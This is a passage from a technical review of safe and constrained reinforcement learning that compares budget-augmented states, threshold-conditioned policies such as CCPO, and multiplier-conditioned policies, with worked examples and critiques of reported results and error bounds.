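The threshold is the starting value of z, so an operator can change it without altering the policy. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. The policies performed about as well as ones trained for those budgets, although a few episodes went over. A budget of 40 is the easier test because the remaining budget falls to 40 in any training episode that incurs enough cost, but it is never 80 during training.

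Policies trained with starting budgets drawn uniformly from 5 to 100 kept to the limits better than those trained only at 60. The paper's basic implementation divides z by the budget so that it always starts at 1. Dividing by each episode's own budget would make budgets of 40 and 80 indistinguishable to the policy, so a policy for several budgets needs a fixed divisor.

### On average or in every episode

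Carrara and colleagues limit the average cost, and Sootla and colleagues aim to limit the cost of every episode. In the advertising example, a limit of 6 on the average allows the plan that earns 15 and costs 11 for keen users and 1 for lukewarm ones. If no user may cost more than 6, the planner can spend at most 5 after the first advertisement, whether the user is keen or lukewarm, and earns 10.

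Sootla and colleagues measured the difference on Point Goal, a simulated task in which a robot must reach a goal without entering a nearby hazard. The budget was 20. The figures come from training episodes, and a higher score is better.

| Training method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 | 2.89 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 | 2.96 |
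| Constrained policy optimisation | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 | 2.93 |
| Limit on the worst 1% of episodes | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 | 2.90 |
| Sauté | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.77 |

With a Lagrange multiplier, the average cost was within the limit, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. The comparison is a little unfair to the methods that limit the average. An agent trained with no constraint also had an average cost below 20, so the limit did not require those methods to change the agent's behavior.

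Sauté's average score was about 6% lower than the Lagrangian method's. At least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, so its average cost of 0.19 must have come from at most 1% of episodes, whose costs averaged 19 or more. Sootla and colleagues report that a few test episodes exceeded the budget, so the policy was very safe in this task but not safe with probability one.

The stricter limit also has a drawback when outcomes are random, because the agent must keep enough budget to cover the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. For such problems, the budget can be updated in ways other than subtracting the actual cost. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't track a budget and instead add the Lagrange multiplier to the state.

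### Simmer: raising the budget during training

Sauté doesn't prevent violations while the agent is learning. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla and colleagues try to reduce them with Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the target. They had noticed that lower budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training, perhaps because an agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

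Simmer has two versions. PI Simmer uses a proportional-integral (PI) controller. After each round of training, it compares the observed cost with a planned schedule of budgets and changes the next budget in proportion to the current gap and the sum of recent gaps, up to a maximum step. Q Simmer needs only a list of budgets. A small Q-learning agent moves up or down the list and is rewarded for lowering the budget after unsafe rounds and raising it after very safe ones.

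On a pendulum with a limit on every episode, both versions reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, and PI Simmer did better. Neither removed the burst of violations at the start, which Sootla and colleagues regard as unavoidable for an agent that begins with no knowledge of its environment. They also acknowledge that the method has no provable safety guarantee and needs more data because it trains for a series of budgets.

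The same experiments tested giving the policy its remaining budget when the limit applies to the average cost, although in theory the best policy doesn't need it in that case. With identical settings, a standard Lagrangian method had trouble converging on the pendulum task. When the policy received its remaining budget as an input, the average cost almost never exceeded the limit, and adjusting the budget during training became unnecessary. Sootla and colleagues argue that without this input the agent learns of a violation only after the episode, whereas with it the agent can tell at every step how close it is to one. They conclude that safe reinforcement learning needs the safety state to be effective, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that the extra input makes training easier. The pendulum results come from three runs, and the researchers concede that tuning could improve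 the standard method.

On harder robot tasks, Simmer raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. It earned rewards similar to those of a strong Lagrangian method and generally incurred less cost, both during training and in the final policy.

### A safety budget for generated text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Sauté construction to language models. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate model assigns a safety cost to the unfinished response. The remaining budget follows the same update as in Sauté, and a large penalty applies once the budget runs out.

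Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It trains a small critic network to predict how well a partial response will turn out, based on the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget. During generation, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes. Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy found from the internal activations is also valid for the text. As with Sauté, the proof that responses are safe with probability one requires a policy with a finite expected loss under the infinite penalty.

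InferenceGuard produced safe responses 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The Alpaca result is well short of the "almost surely" in the paper's title. The search can only choose among continuations that the language model proposes, and the penalty and critic are approximations. The budget also limits the cost model's score, so harmful text that the cost model doesn't detect uses none of the budget. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead guides the search with a score, derived from a Lagrangian, that combines helpfulness and harm.

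### A bounded penalty for tasks without an end

Sauté's theory relies on an infinite penalty, which is awkward for an agent that will make mistakes while it learns. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses a bounded penalty instead. Its tasks never reset, and both reward and cost are long-run averages. The safety state z starts at zero, rises whenever a step's cost exceeds the limit and falls whenever the cost is below it.

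The agent's reward at each step is r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z′ is the next value of z. The function Φ is zero for negative z, curves upwards for small positive z and then becomes linear. Its slope works like a Lagrange multiplier that depends on past behaviour. The penalty per unit of further violation starts at zero and rises with the accumulated violation until it reaches a ceiling, which Yu and colleagues set at twice the largest value that the optimal multiplier can take. When the adjusted rewards are added up, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the ordinary total reward minus Φ at the final z.

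Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the reward lost while learning and the total violation grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps T, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate for both at once. The best efficient methods for this class of problems had previously achieved T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the new rate gives 1,000 and the old one 10,000. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fixed reward function. Lagrangian methods keep changing the multiplier, which changes the reward that the agent is trying to learn, whereas here only z changes, by a known rule.

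The result applies to problems with finitely many states, and the algorithm must know how much slack the constraint has. The guarantee covers the total violation, so a careful period can offset an earlier unsafe one. The threshold is part of the constraint function, so an operator who wants a different limit must rerun the planning step, although the estimates of how the environment behaves would still be valid.

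## How can one network obey thresholds it was not trained on?

The simplest threshold-conditioned policy is an ordinary network that takes the threshold ε as an input alongside the state. At the start of each episode, the trainer picks ε and runs a standard constrained algorithm with ε as the cost limit. The network accepts any number, so one trained at thresholds of 20 and 40 can also be run at 30, in the hope that its cost will be about 30.

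Training a network at cost thresholds of 20 and 40 doesn't guarantee that it will obey a threshold of 30. Two networks can behave identically at 20 and 40 but differently at 30, and no training episode would show which of them is right. The critic, which estimates Q-values, has the same problem because it has to predict the cost of actions under a threshold that no agent has followed. If its prediction is too low, the policy exceeds the threshold.

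A policy can violate even the thresholds it was trained on if they all share one Lagrange multiplier. Suppose half the episodes have a threshold of 10 and half have 50, and the policy incurs a cost of 20 in all of them. The average cost is 20 and the average threshold is 30, so the multiplier λ falls to zero, although half the episodes cost twice their limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* warns of this kind of pooling, in which a policy exceeds tight budgets and offsets the excess by staying well under generous ones. One remedy is to let the multiplier depend on the threshold too.

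### A walking robot with an adjustable minimum speed

Bohez and colleagues did this in 2019 with a minimum reward instead of a maximum cost. They minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ ρ, where ρ is the lowest acceptable reward. The trade-off is the same as before. With the three policies A, B and C from earlier, a budget of 6 allows a reward of at most 20, and a minimum reward of 20 requires a cost of at least 6, so the same mixture of A and B solves both problems. The multiplier becomes its reciprocal, 0.4 units of cost per unit of reward instead of 2.5 units of reward per unit of cost. A violation now means the reward is below ρ, and the most demanding thresholds are the highest ones instead of the lowest.

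The policy, the critic and the multiplier all receive a target z, which the trainer draws at random. The objective is

E_z [ max over π of E_s [ min over λ(s, z) ≥ 0 of E_a [ λ(s, z) (Q_r(s, a, z) − V̄(z)) − Q_c(s, a, z) ] ] ].

Here V̄(z) is the future reward that the target requires. For a minimum speed of z at every step, V̄(z) = z/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 a speed of 0.5 metres per second requires a value of 50. If the expected future reward from a state is below V̄(z), the bracket is negative and the inner minimisation raises λ for that state and target. If it is above V̄(z), the minimisation lowers λ there, which gives saving energy more weight.

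A single network outputs λ, Q_r and Q_c, on the assumption that similar states need similar multipliers. Early in training the robot can't walk, so λ can grow very large and make learning unstable. Bohez and colleagues therefore divide the weighted combination of reward and cost by λ + 1, so that the weights add up to one.

They tested the method on a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg. It walked over rough ground that changed in every episode, with noisy sensors, a 20-millisecond control delay and random pushes. The reward was forward speed, and the cost was motor power plus a penalty whenever a leg hit the body. With a fixed target of 0.5 metres per second, an agent with one multiplier for all states swung between walking too slowly and too fast during training. An agent with a separate multiplier for each state followed the target more closely.

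The adjustable agent trained on targets drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.5 metres per second. The table compares it with agents that Bohez and colleagues trained separately for each target. The figures are averages over four training runs.

| Target speed (m/s) | Adjustable agent: actual speed minus target | Adjustable agent: penalty (W) | Separate agents: penalty (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 142 | 127 |
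| 0.2 | +0.04 | 175 | 107 |
| 0.3 | +0.02 | 188 | 90 |
| 0.4 | +0.05 | 253 | 133 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 361 | 143 |
| 0.6 | −0.04 | 774 | – |

The adjustable agent met the minimum on average at every target in its training range, and never overshot it by more than 0.05 metres per second. No agent with a fixed weight on power did both, even though these agents also received the target speed as an input and got no reward for exceeding it. The robot stood still at every target with the heaviest weight, and walked between 0.27 and 0.42 metres per second too fast with the lightest. With one intermediate weight, it overshot by 0.21 at a target of 0.1 but by only 0.01 at a target of 0.5, so the right weight depends on the target.

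At 0.5 metres per second, however, the adjustable agent's penalty was two and a half times that of the separate agent. Bohez and colleagues explain that different speeds call for different ways of walking, but the adjustable policy mostly changes the length of its stride. They suspect their network was too simple to learn several gaits.

The last row is the only one outside the training range. When the target rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the actual speed rose only from 0.55 to 0.56, while the penalty more than doubled. The policy had learned to take longer steps for higher targets, which worked up to 0.5, but just beyond that the legs began to collide. The other rows are a weaker test of generalisation, because training sampled targets from a continuous range with no gaps.

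### A critic that separates the threshold from the situation

Yao and colleagues deliberately have their agents collect experience at only a few thresholds, and the policy must then handle the values in between and somewhat beyond. Their method, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), first trains a critic that covers every threshold and then uses it to work out what the policy should do at each one.

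The critic has a restricted form:

Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε).

The critic computes one product for reward and another for cost. For each, it multiplies two vectors of M numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The vector ψ(s, a) depends on the state and action but not on the threshold, while z(ε) depends only on the threshold.

Suppose M is 2 and z(ε) is (1, ε). Every Q-value is then a straight line in ε, with its intercept and slope given by ψ. If an action leads to a future cost of 12 at a threshold of 20 and 22 at a threshold of 40, the critic predicts 17 at a threshold of 30, even though no agent has acted under that threshold. In CCPO, the network learns z(ε) and M can be larger, so Q-values can be curves instead of straight lines. But the Q-values for all states and actions are still combinations of the same M functions of ε. An ordinary network that takes ε as an input could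 learn a differently shaped curve for each state, and data at only three thresholds would do little to prevent this.

The idea comes from successor features, a technique for reusing value estimates when the reward changes. Yao and colleagues apply it to changes in the cost threshold.

### Computing the right behaviour before learning it

The second part of CCPO alternates between two steps. In the first, the algorithm takes a threshold ε and the current policy π_old, and looks for a better distribution over actions, q(a|s, ε). This distribution should have the highest possible average Q_r, subject to two conditions:

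- its average Q_c must be at most ε;
- its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_old, a measure of how much two distributions differ, must be at most κ.

The second condition keeps the update small enough for the critic's estimates to remain useful. Searching directly for network parameters under these conditions would be a non-convex problem. Searching for q is convex, and the solution has a closed form:

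q(a|s, ε) ∝ π_old(a|s, ε) exp[ (Q_r(s, a|ε) − λ Q_c(s, a|ε)) / η ].

So the improved policy is the old one, reweighted in favour of actions with high reward and low cost. λ is the usual price on cost. The temperature η determines how strongly the values affect the probabilities, with a high temperature leaving the old policy almost unchanged. Both numbers come from a small convex problem:

minimise λε + ηκ + η E_s log E_a exp[ (Q_r − λ Q_c) / η ] over λ ≥ 0 and η ≥ 0,

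where the actions a come from π_old. The limit enters directly through the term λε. A higher ε makes a large λ more expensive, so the solution has a lower price on cost and a bolder policy.

For example, suppose the old policy chooses a cautious action, with Q_r = 10 and Q_c = 2, and a bold one, with Q_r = 30 and Q_c = 10, equally often. At a temperature of 4, setting λ = 2 gives the bold action a probability of 73% and an average cost of about 7.8 across the two actions. Raising λ to 3 reduces the probability to 27% and the average cost to about 4.2. At λ = 2.5, the two actions stay equally likely and the average cost is 6.

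In the second step, the network is trained to reproduce q by supervised learning. For each state and threshold, training raises the probability of the actions that are likely under q. The training objective is averaged over all the thresholds in use, and a further limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the policy from changing too much at any one of them. The cycle then repeats from the new policy.

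Computing q for a threshold requires the critic but no episodes at that threshold. The trainer can therefore compute q at 25 or 55 and train the network on it, even if agents have only acted at 20, 40 and 60. An "unseen" threshold in this work is one at which no agent collected experience, though the network may still have received it as an input during supervised training. Obeying such a threshold is a weaker achievement than obeying one that played no part in training, but arguably a more practical one, since experience is the hardest part to obtain. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed to solve for λ and η makes CCPO slower than ordinary Lagrangian methods.

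### Five robot tasks, thirteen thresholds

The experiments used simulated robots from a public benchmark: a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for moving around a large circle and incurs cost when it leaves a safe region smaller than the circle. In the Run tasks, it earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit.

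Yao and colleagues had agents collect experience at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, then tested the resulting policies at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. They compared CCPO with four alternatives. Two add the threshold to the network's inputs and train with a Lagrange multiplier, one using the algorithm SAC and the other DDPG. The other two train separate policies at 20, 40 and 60, using PPO or TRPO, and blend their actions for other thresholds. Each cell below gives the average constraint violation, with the average reward in brackets.

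| Task | CCPO | Input only, SAC | Input only, DDPG | Blend, PPO | Blend, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 (711) | 5.32 (774) | 2.81 (763) | 3.11 (638) | 4.50 (699) |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 (406) | 12.18 (332) | 14.48 (449) | 9.09 (440) | 7.84 (461) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 (631) | 13.24 (694) | 19.62 (735) | 0.45 (393) | 6.55 (381) |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 (459) | 8.66 (356) | 11.33 (245) | 9.46 (399) | 47.97 (462) |
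| Ant-Run | 3.13 (661) | 8.47 (616) | 23.69 (595) | 5.16 (636) | 0.22 (630) |

CCPO had the lowest violation in four of the five tasks, usually by a wide margin. The average limit in the test was 40, so a violation of 0.59 is about 1.5% of that. The input-only policies exceeded their limits by 7% to 59%. Some input-only policies earned more reward on the Circle tasks, but only while exceeding their cost limits.

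On Ant-Run, the TRPO blend had a violation of 0.22 against CCPO's 3.13, and earned only about 5% less reward. Under the ranking rule stated by Yao and colleagues, safety comes first and reward decides only between safe methods, so the blend is the better policy there. They nevertheless describe all the baselines as generalising poorly on the three harder tasks. The PPO blend's violation of 0.45 on Drone-Circle doesn't fit that description either, although its reward was much lower than CCPO's.

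The averages also don't show directly at which thresholds the violations occurred. Ten of the thirteen test thresholds were not used to collect data, so the average violation over those ten can be at most 1.3 times the overall average, which would happen if every violation occurred there. On Ball-Circle, the reported averages are 0.83 for thresholds without data and 0.59 overall, a ratio of 1.4, and two of the drone results also exceed the limit. The averages must therefore come from a slightly different set of thresholds than the stated one. They still suggest that nearly all of CCPO's violations on these three tasks happened at thresholds without data, but on Car-Circle the violation at those thresholds was slightly below the overall average.

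Two further experiments each removed one part of CCPO. Removing the factorised critic raised the average violation over the five tasks from about 1.2 to 5.9, while removing the computed target policies raised it to about 2.0. The critic therefore seems to contribute most of the safety, except on Ball-Circle, where removing it did not change the violation. In some tasks, the target policies matter more for reward than for safety. On Ant-Run, removing them lowered the reward from 661 to 466 but raised the violation only from 3.13 to 3.51.

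The gap between CCPO and the input-only policies calls for caution because those policies trained only at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60. In online training, the trainer can just as easily draw a new threshold for every episode, as Bohez, Carrara and Sootla and their colleagues all did. Training at three fixed thresholds makes sense if, for example, a site permits a robot to operate only at a few approved limits. Otherwise, the natural baseline for CCPO is an input-only policy trained across the whole range, with a multiplier that depends on the threshold. The main comparison does not include one.

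### Blending the actions of fixed-threshold policies

The blending baselines use the two trained policies whose thresholds, ε₁ and ε₂, are closest to the requested ε. Their weights are

w₁ = (ε₂ − ε)/(ε₂ − ε₁) and w₂ = (ε − ε₁)/(ε₂ − ε₁).

At a threshold of 30, the policies for 20 and 40 each have a weight of one half. At 10, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so the blend moves from the policy for 20 further away from the policy for 40. Yao and colleagues write the formula as a combination of policies, but negative weights would not give valid probabilities. The formula makes sense as a blend of the policies' actions. This fits its origin in control theory, where an engineer may scale a corrective input in proportion to how cautious the system should be.

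For thresholds between ε₁ and ε₂, these weights would give the right average cost if the agent used them to choose one policy for each whole episode. Blending actions at every step does not guarantee this, as explained earlier.

The results match this. Blending worked tolerably on Ball-Circle and Car-Circle, which have simple dynamics and few action variables. On Drone-Circle, the TRPO blend's average reward was 381 over all thresholds but 292 over those that no policy was trained for, so the individual policies must have earned roughly twice as much at their own thresholds as the blends earned elsewhere. On Drone-Run, the TRPO blends were unsafe at thresholds that no policy was trained for, exceeding the limit by 60 on average, more than most of the limits themselves.

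Yao and colleagues then gave the TRPO blend twice as many training thresholds (20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70). Over four tasks, its average violation fell from 16.72 to 12.49, compared with 0.69 for CCPO with three thresholds. Its average reward was 506, compared with 552 for CCPO. They conclude that CCPO uses thresholds at least twice as efficiently as "exhaustively training" separate agents.

The experiment doesn't test training a separate policy for every threshold, because seven of the thirteen test thresholds still relied on blending. The averages also depend heavily on one task. Without Drone-Run, doubling the number of training thresholds slightly raised the TRPO blend's violation, from 6.3 to 6.6, and on Car-Circle it rose from 7.84 to 11.90. If separate policies were the main source of the violations, adding policies should have helped more.

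The size of CCPO's advantage also depends on the baseline. Yao and colleagues call the TRPO blend the strongest baseline, and it did earn more reward than the PPO blend. But on the same four tasks, the PPO blend with only three thresholds had an average violation of about 5.5, less than half that of the TRPO blend with six. The four tasks also leave out Ant-Run, the one that CCPO lost. CCPO's average violation is still much lower than either blend's, at about one-eighth of the PPO blend's and one-eighteenth of the TRPO blend's.

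Policies retrained for each limit are an imperfect baseline for judging adjustable policies, because they can miss the limits they were trained on. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, trained two safe reinforcement learning algorithms separately at each of four limits on motor power. After five million steps, both algorithms still had average costs above the strictest limit. One of them also played least accurately at the loosest limit, although loosening a limit can never make the best achievable performance worse.

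### What the error bound assumes

CCPO comes with a theorem about thresholds that no agent has followed. It makes two assumptions. The true Q-values must factorise as ψ(s, a) · z(ε), and each entry of z(ε) must be a polynomial of degree p in ε, plus a random remainder with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of at most σ. If N training thresholds divide the interval from ε_L to ε_H evenly, then with confidence 1 − α the critic's error at any threshold in the interval is at most

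u · B(p) · σK√M / N^β(p).

Here u is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence, about 1.96 for 95%. K is the largest size any entry of ψ can have, M is the number of entries, and B and β are functions of the polynomial degree. Yao and colleagues prove the same bound for the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds ε.

The factorisation alone is a mild assumption if M can be large. The polynomial assumption is more restrictive, because the best reward can have kinks as the budget changes. In the example with policies A, B and C, the curve has a kink at a budget of 10. A quadratic that matches the best reward at budgets of 2, 16 and 30 gives 25.1 at a budget of 10, where the true value is 30. More training thresholds would not remove this error, because no quadratic has a kink. The error is largest near the point where the best behaviour changes. A polynomial of higher degree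 can follow the kink more closely but needs more thresholds to determine its coefficients.

Yao and colleagues remark that a higher degree p makes the error fall faster as N grows, so a more flexible model needs less data. But the three thresholds used in the experiments can determine at most a quadratic, since infinitely many cubics pass through any three points. If z(ε) is exactly polynomial, then σ is zero and so is the error bound, for any N. This would imply a perfect critic from a single training threshold, which isn't enough to determine even a straight line. The theorem can hold only if N exceeds p, so it is of little use for the small numbers of thresholds for which CCPO is most attractive.

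The bound on violation also has no term for the policy network's error in copying q. Even if the critic is accurate at a threshold of 30, the network could still imitate the wrong behaviour there. The theorem gives a plausible reason why sharing a few smooth curves across all states should help at thresholds between those used in training, but the evidence that it helps by a useful amount comes from the experiments.

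With several limits, evenly spaced thresholds produce too many combinations to cover easily. Three values for each of four limits make 81 combinations. *CORMA* (2026), which learns from recorded data, tests whether a policy can adapt to combinations of budgets absent from training.

### Between the training thresholds and beyond them

In the CCPO experiments, six of the ten test thresholds without data lie between 20 and 60. The policy has to extrapolate to the other four, which are 10, 15, 65 and 70. The theorem covers only the interval that the training thresholds divide. If that interval runs from 20 to 60, the theorem does not cover these four. A wider interval could include them, but the critic would still have data on only one side of each, and its estimates there would depend on the polynomial continuing in the same way.

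Extrapolating to lower cost thresholds is riskier than extrapolating to higher ones. A policy that treats 70 as if it were 60 stays safe but leaves some of its budget unused, while one that treats 10 as if it were 20 may incur twice the permitted cost. The best behaviour at low thresholds is also likely to differ most from anything in the data, because an agent with a limit of 20 never has to learn to be very cautious. The reported averages combine interpolation with extrapolation in both directions, so good scores at 65 and 70 can offset a bad one at 10.

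Bohez and colleagues require a minimum speed, so thresholds above the training range are the dangerous ones. Their robot failed in this way at 0.6 metres per second, only 20% above the highest training target.

The choice of input also affects which values an agent experiences. In Sauté RL, the input is the remaining budget, which falls during an episode, so the agent gains experience with lower values. CCPO's input stays at the original threshold, so its agents experience a value of 10 only if someone sets the threshold to 10. For either method, the simplest protection is to include the lowest limit operators may need in the training thresholds.

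### Online methods since CCPO

More recent work mostly trains the policy on many budgets from the start and tests whether it can adjust to other changes at the same time. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) combines an adjustable budget with unfamiliar tasks. The input to its agent, SCARED, includes a record of the agent's earlier episodes, so the agent can learn where the hazards are over several attempts at a new task without changing its network parameters. The agent also receives the cost it may still incur (the cost-to-go), which starts at the user's budget in every episode.

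Each attempt has to meet the budget on average, including the early ones, when the agent knows least. A separate multiplier for each attempt would fix the number of attempts in advance, and later multipliers would receive fewer updates. A single ordinary multiplier would penalise attempts that were already safe. Moeini and colleagues therefore subtract

λ Σₖ max(0, Cₖ − ε)

from the total reward, where Cₖ is the expected cost of attempt k. Costs below the budget carry no penalty. After each update, the algorithm changes λ according to the attempt with the largest excess.

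This is an exact penalty, which means that a finite λ can give the same solution as the constraint. In the example with policies A, B and C, a penalty of 3 per unit of average cost above the budget makes the correct mixture the best choice at budgets of 6 and 20. An ordinary multiplier of 3 would select A at both. The penalty only has to exceed the highest optimal multiplier, which is 2.5 here, so one value can work for every achievable budget. Moeini and colleagues prove that any stable end point of their updates meets the constraints and has the highest possible reward, if the usual duality conditions hold.

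In one task used by Moeini and colleagues, the agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles and can see only its own position. The obstacles and the goal were mostly near the centre of the grid during training and mostly near the edge in the tests. The researchers tried 100 budgets in each environment, ranging from 1 to 10 on the grid and from 10 to 50 in a version with simulated robots. A larger budget consistently led to more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within their budgets. A comparison agent that had learned to imitate the training histories of other safe agents did not respond consistently to the budget, and on the grid its reward tended to fall as the budget rose.

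SCARED's test is harder than CCPO's because the task changes along with the limit, but easier because SCARED trained on a wide variety of budgets. The results therefore show that an adjustable limit can still work when the task changes, but provide less evidence about limits far from those in training.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* extends the question to language models that use tools. The agents wrote code to complete tasks over many turns, under a limit on tokens, tool calls or steps. Each turn's prompt stated the original and remaining budgets in ordinary language. During training, each episode's budget was drawn at random from a fixed list.

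One comparison agent received the same budget information but earned reward only for completing the task. It succeeded within budget substantially less often than agents whose reward depended on the budget. Giving a policy its limit as input is therefore not enough, even if the policy can process text. The improvements carried over to budgets outside the training list, to harder tasks, and to a different benchmark.

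The same study compared eleven reward schemes, and none was best on every measure. A fixed negative reward for exceeding the budget generally led to the fewest exceeded budgets. A penalty that grew smoothly with the excess most often gave the highest success rate within a particular budget. Another scheme combined a penalty on the excess with a separate penalty weight for each training budget, which rose when agents often exceeded that budget. On average, this scheme came closest to the best result at each budget. Separate weights prevent the pooling problem described at the start of this section, and since they are used only in training, an operator can enter a new budget without having to guess a weight.

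Another response to imperfect generalisation is to stop assuming that a policy's actual cost will match the cost requested. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) plotted requested against actual cost for policies trained on recorded data with a reward target and a cost target as inputs. Some policies exceeded the requested cost, some stayed well below it, and some did one or the other depending on the value requested, but the relationship between requested and actual cost was regular enough to learn.

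Wachi and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and adjust only its reward and cost targets. If the limit is 20 and a cost target of 20 produces a cost of 26, their method might lower the target to 14. The method runs the policy, measures the reward and cost, and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried targets and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. It then tries only targets that the model predicts to be safe with high confidence. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this process stays within the limit throughout and ends with nearly the best targets. The proof assumes that the environment is almost deterministic and that the recorded data include outcomes near the targets.

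This calibration does not depend on how the policy was trained, so it could in principle correct a CCPO policy that exceeds a cost threshold of 10. However, it requires test episodes at deployment before the operator can rely on a new limit. It can also only choose among behaviours that the network already has, so it cannot help if every input makes the legs collide, as happens with the Minitaur above 0.5 metres per second.

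## Can conditioning on a Lagrange multiplier do the same job?

CCPO and the Minitaur's controller both have to learn, during training, how heavily to weight cost for each limit. A multiplier-conditioned policy takes this weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, as its extra input instead of the threshold ε. Nobody has to choose a limit before training it, and the λ that suits a given limit is found at run time.

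This is possible because the threshold stops mattering once λ is fixed. Multiplying out the Lagrangian gives

R(π) − λ(C(π) − ε) = R(π) − λC(π) + λε.

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. At λ = 1, for example, the same policy is best whether the budget is 6 or 60. If a network π(a|s, λ) has learned the best behaviour for every λ, an operator with a new limit only has to find the right λ.

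### Why a lookup table is not enough

One approach is to measure the average cost at each λ and store it in a table. With the three policies A, B and C from earlier, the table would contain only three different costs: 2 for λ above 2.5, 10 for λ between 0.5 and 2.5, and 30 for λ below 0.5.

None of these suits a budget of 6. At λ = 2.5, A, B and all their mixtures tie, so training could produce any of them. To be safe, an operator has to choose a λ above 2.5, which gives A and a reward of 10 instead of 20.

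### Changing the price while the agent runs

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues get around this by adjusting λ during operation. In training, they sample λ from a chosen range and reward the agent with r − λ(c − ε) at each step. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with λ as an extra state variable, so any standard algorithm can solve it.

At run time, λ starts at zero and the agent acts in epochs of T₀ steps. After each epoch, the multiplier becomes

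max(0, λ + η(c̄ − ε)),

where c̄ is the average cost per step during the epoch and η is a step size. The threshold influences the agent only through this rule, so an operator can change it without altering the network.

Suppose each epoch is one episode, c̄ is that episode's total cost, the budget is 6 and η is 0.1. The run begins like this:

| Episode | λ | Policy | Cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
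| 1 | 0 | C | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 2.4 | B | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.8 | A | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.4 | B | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.8 | A | 2 | 10.8 |

From the second episode onwards, λ moves back and forth across 2.5, and B and A alternate. Each pair of episodes averages a cost of 6 and a reward of 20, the same as the best mixture. With a budget of 4, the rule would also reach the right proportions without anyone having to calculate them, settling into using A three times for every use of B.

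If λ starts at zero and the update rule never has to clip it there, λ/η equals the total cost so far in excess of the budget. The multiplier therefore tracks past violations, somewhat like the remaining budget in Sauté RL. But λ can't go below zero, so the agent can't build up unlimited credit during low-cost epochs.

This also explains why the average cost falls so slowly. The agent keeps alternating between A and B only if λ stays near 2.5, so the total excess stays near 25 and the agent never makes up for its high-cost first episode. The average cost is still about 8.2 after 11 episodes and 6.2 after 101. Starting λ at 2.6 would avoid this, because the agent would begin with A and its average cost would never exceed 6. A rough lookup table is therefore still useful for choosing the starting value of λ.

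### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues developed the method for problems that no fixed weighting can solve. One is the monitoring problem mentioned earlier, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base.

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ act as rewards for time spent in each region, while time at the base earns 1. If both are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves less than the two-thirds required for the two regions combined. If the larger one is above 1, the agent goes to that region and never leaves. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward.

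With the run-time rule, the agent met the requirement on average by switching behaviour as soon as a region's multiplier crossed 1. It could switch immediately because its multiplier-conditioned policy had already learned both behaviours. An ordinary method that keeps training while it adjusts the multipliers also met the requirement on average, but it reacted much more slowly. In one case, λ₁ passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about epoch 390,000 because it had to relearn the other behaviour first, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime.

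### What the theorem guarantees

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the rule works in the long run under three assumptions:

- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare.
- The cost of a single step never differs from its limit by more than a constant B.
- The average cost during an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average cost.

The third condition can fail because each epoch starts in whatever state the previous policy left the agent. A second version of the theorem drops this condition and instead requires a suitable epoch length. Both versions also require the network to have the best policy for each λ that the rule produces.

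Under these assumptions, the long-run average cost is within the limit with probability one, and the expected long-run average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum. The theorem does not show that the policy itself becomes optimal, so the operator can't stop adjusting λ and keep its latest value.

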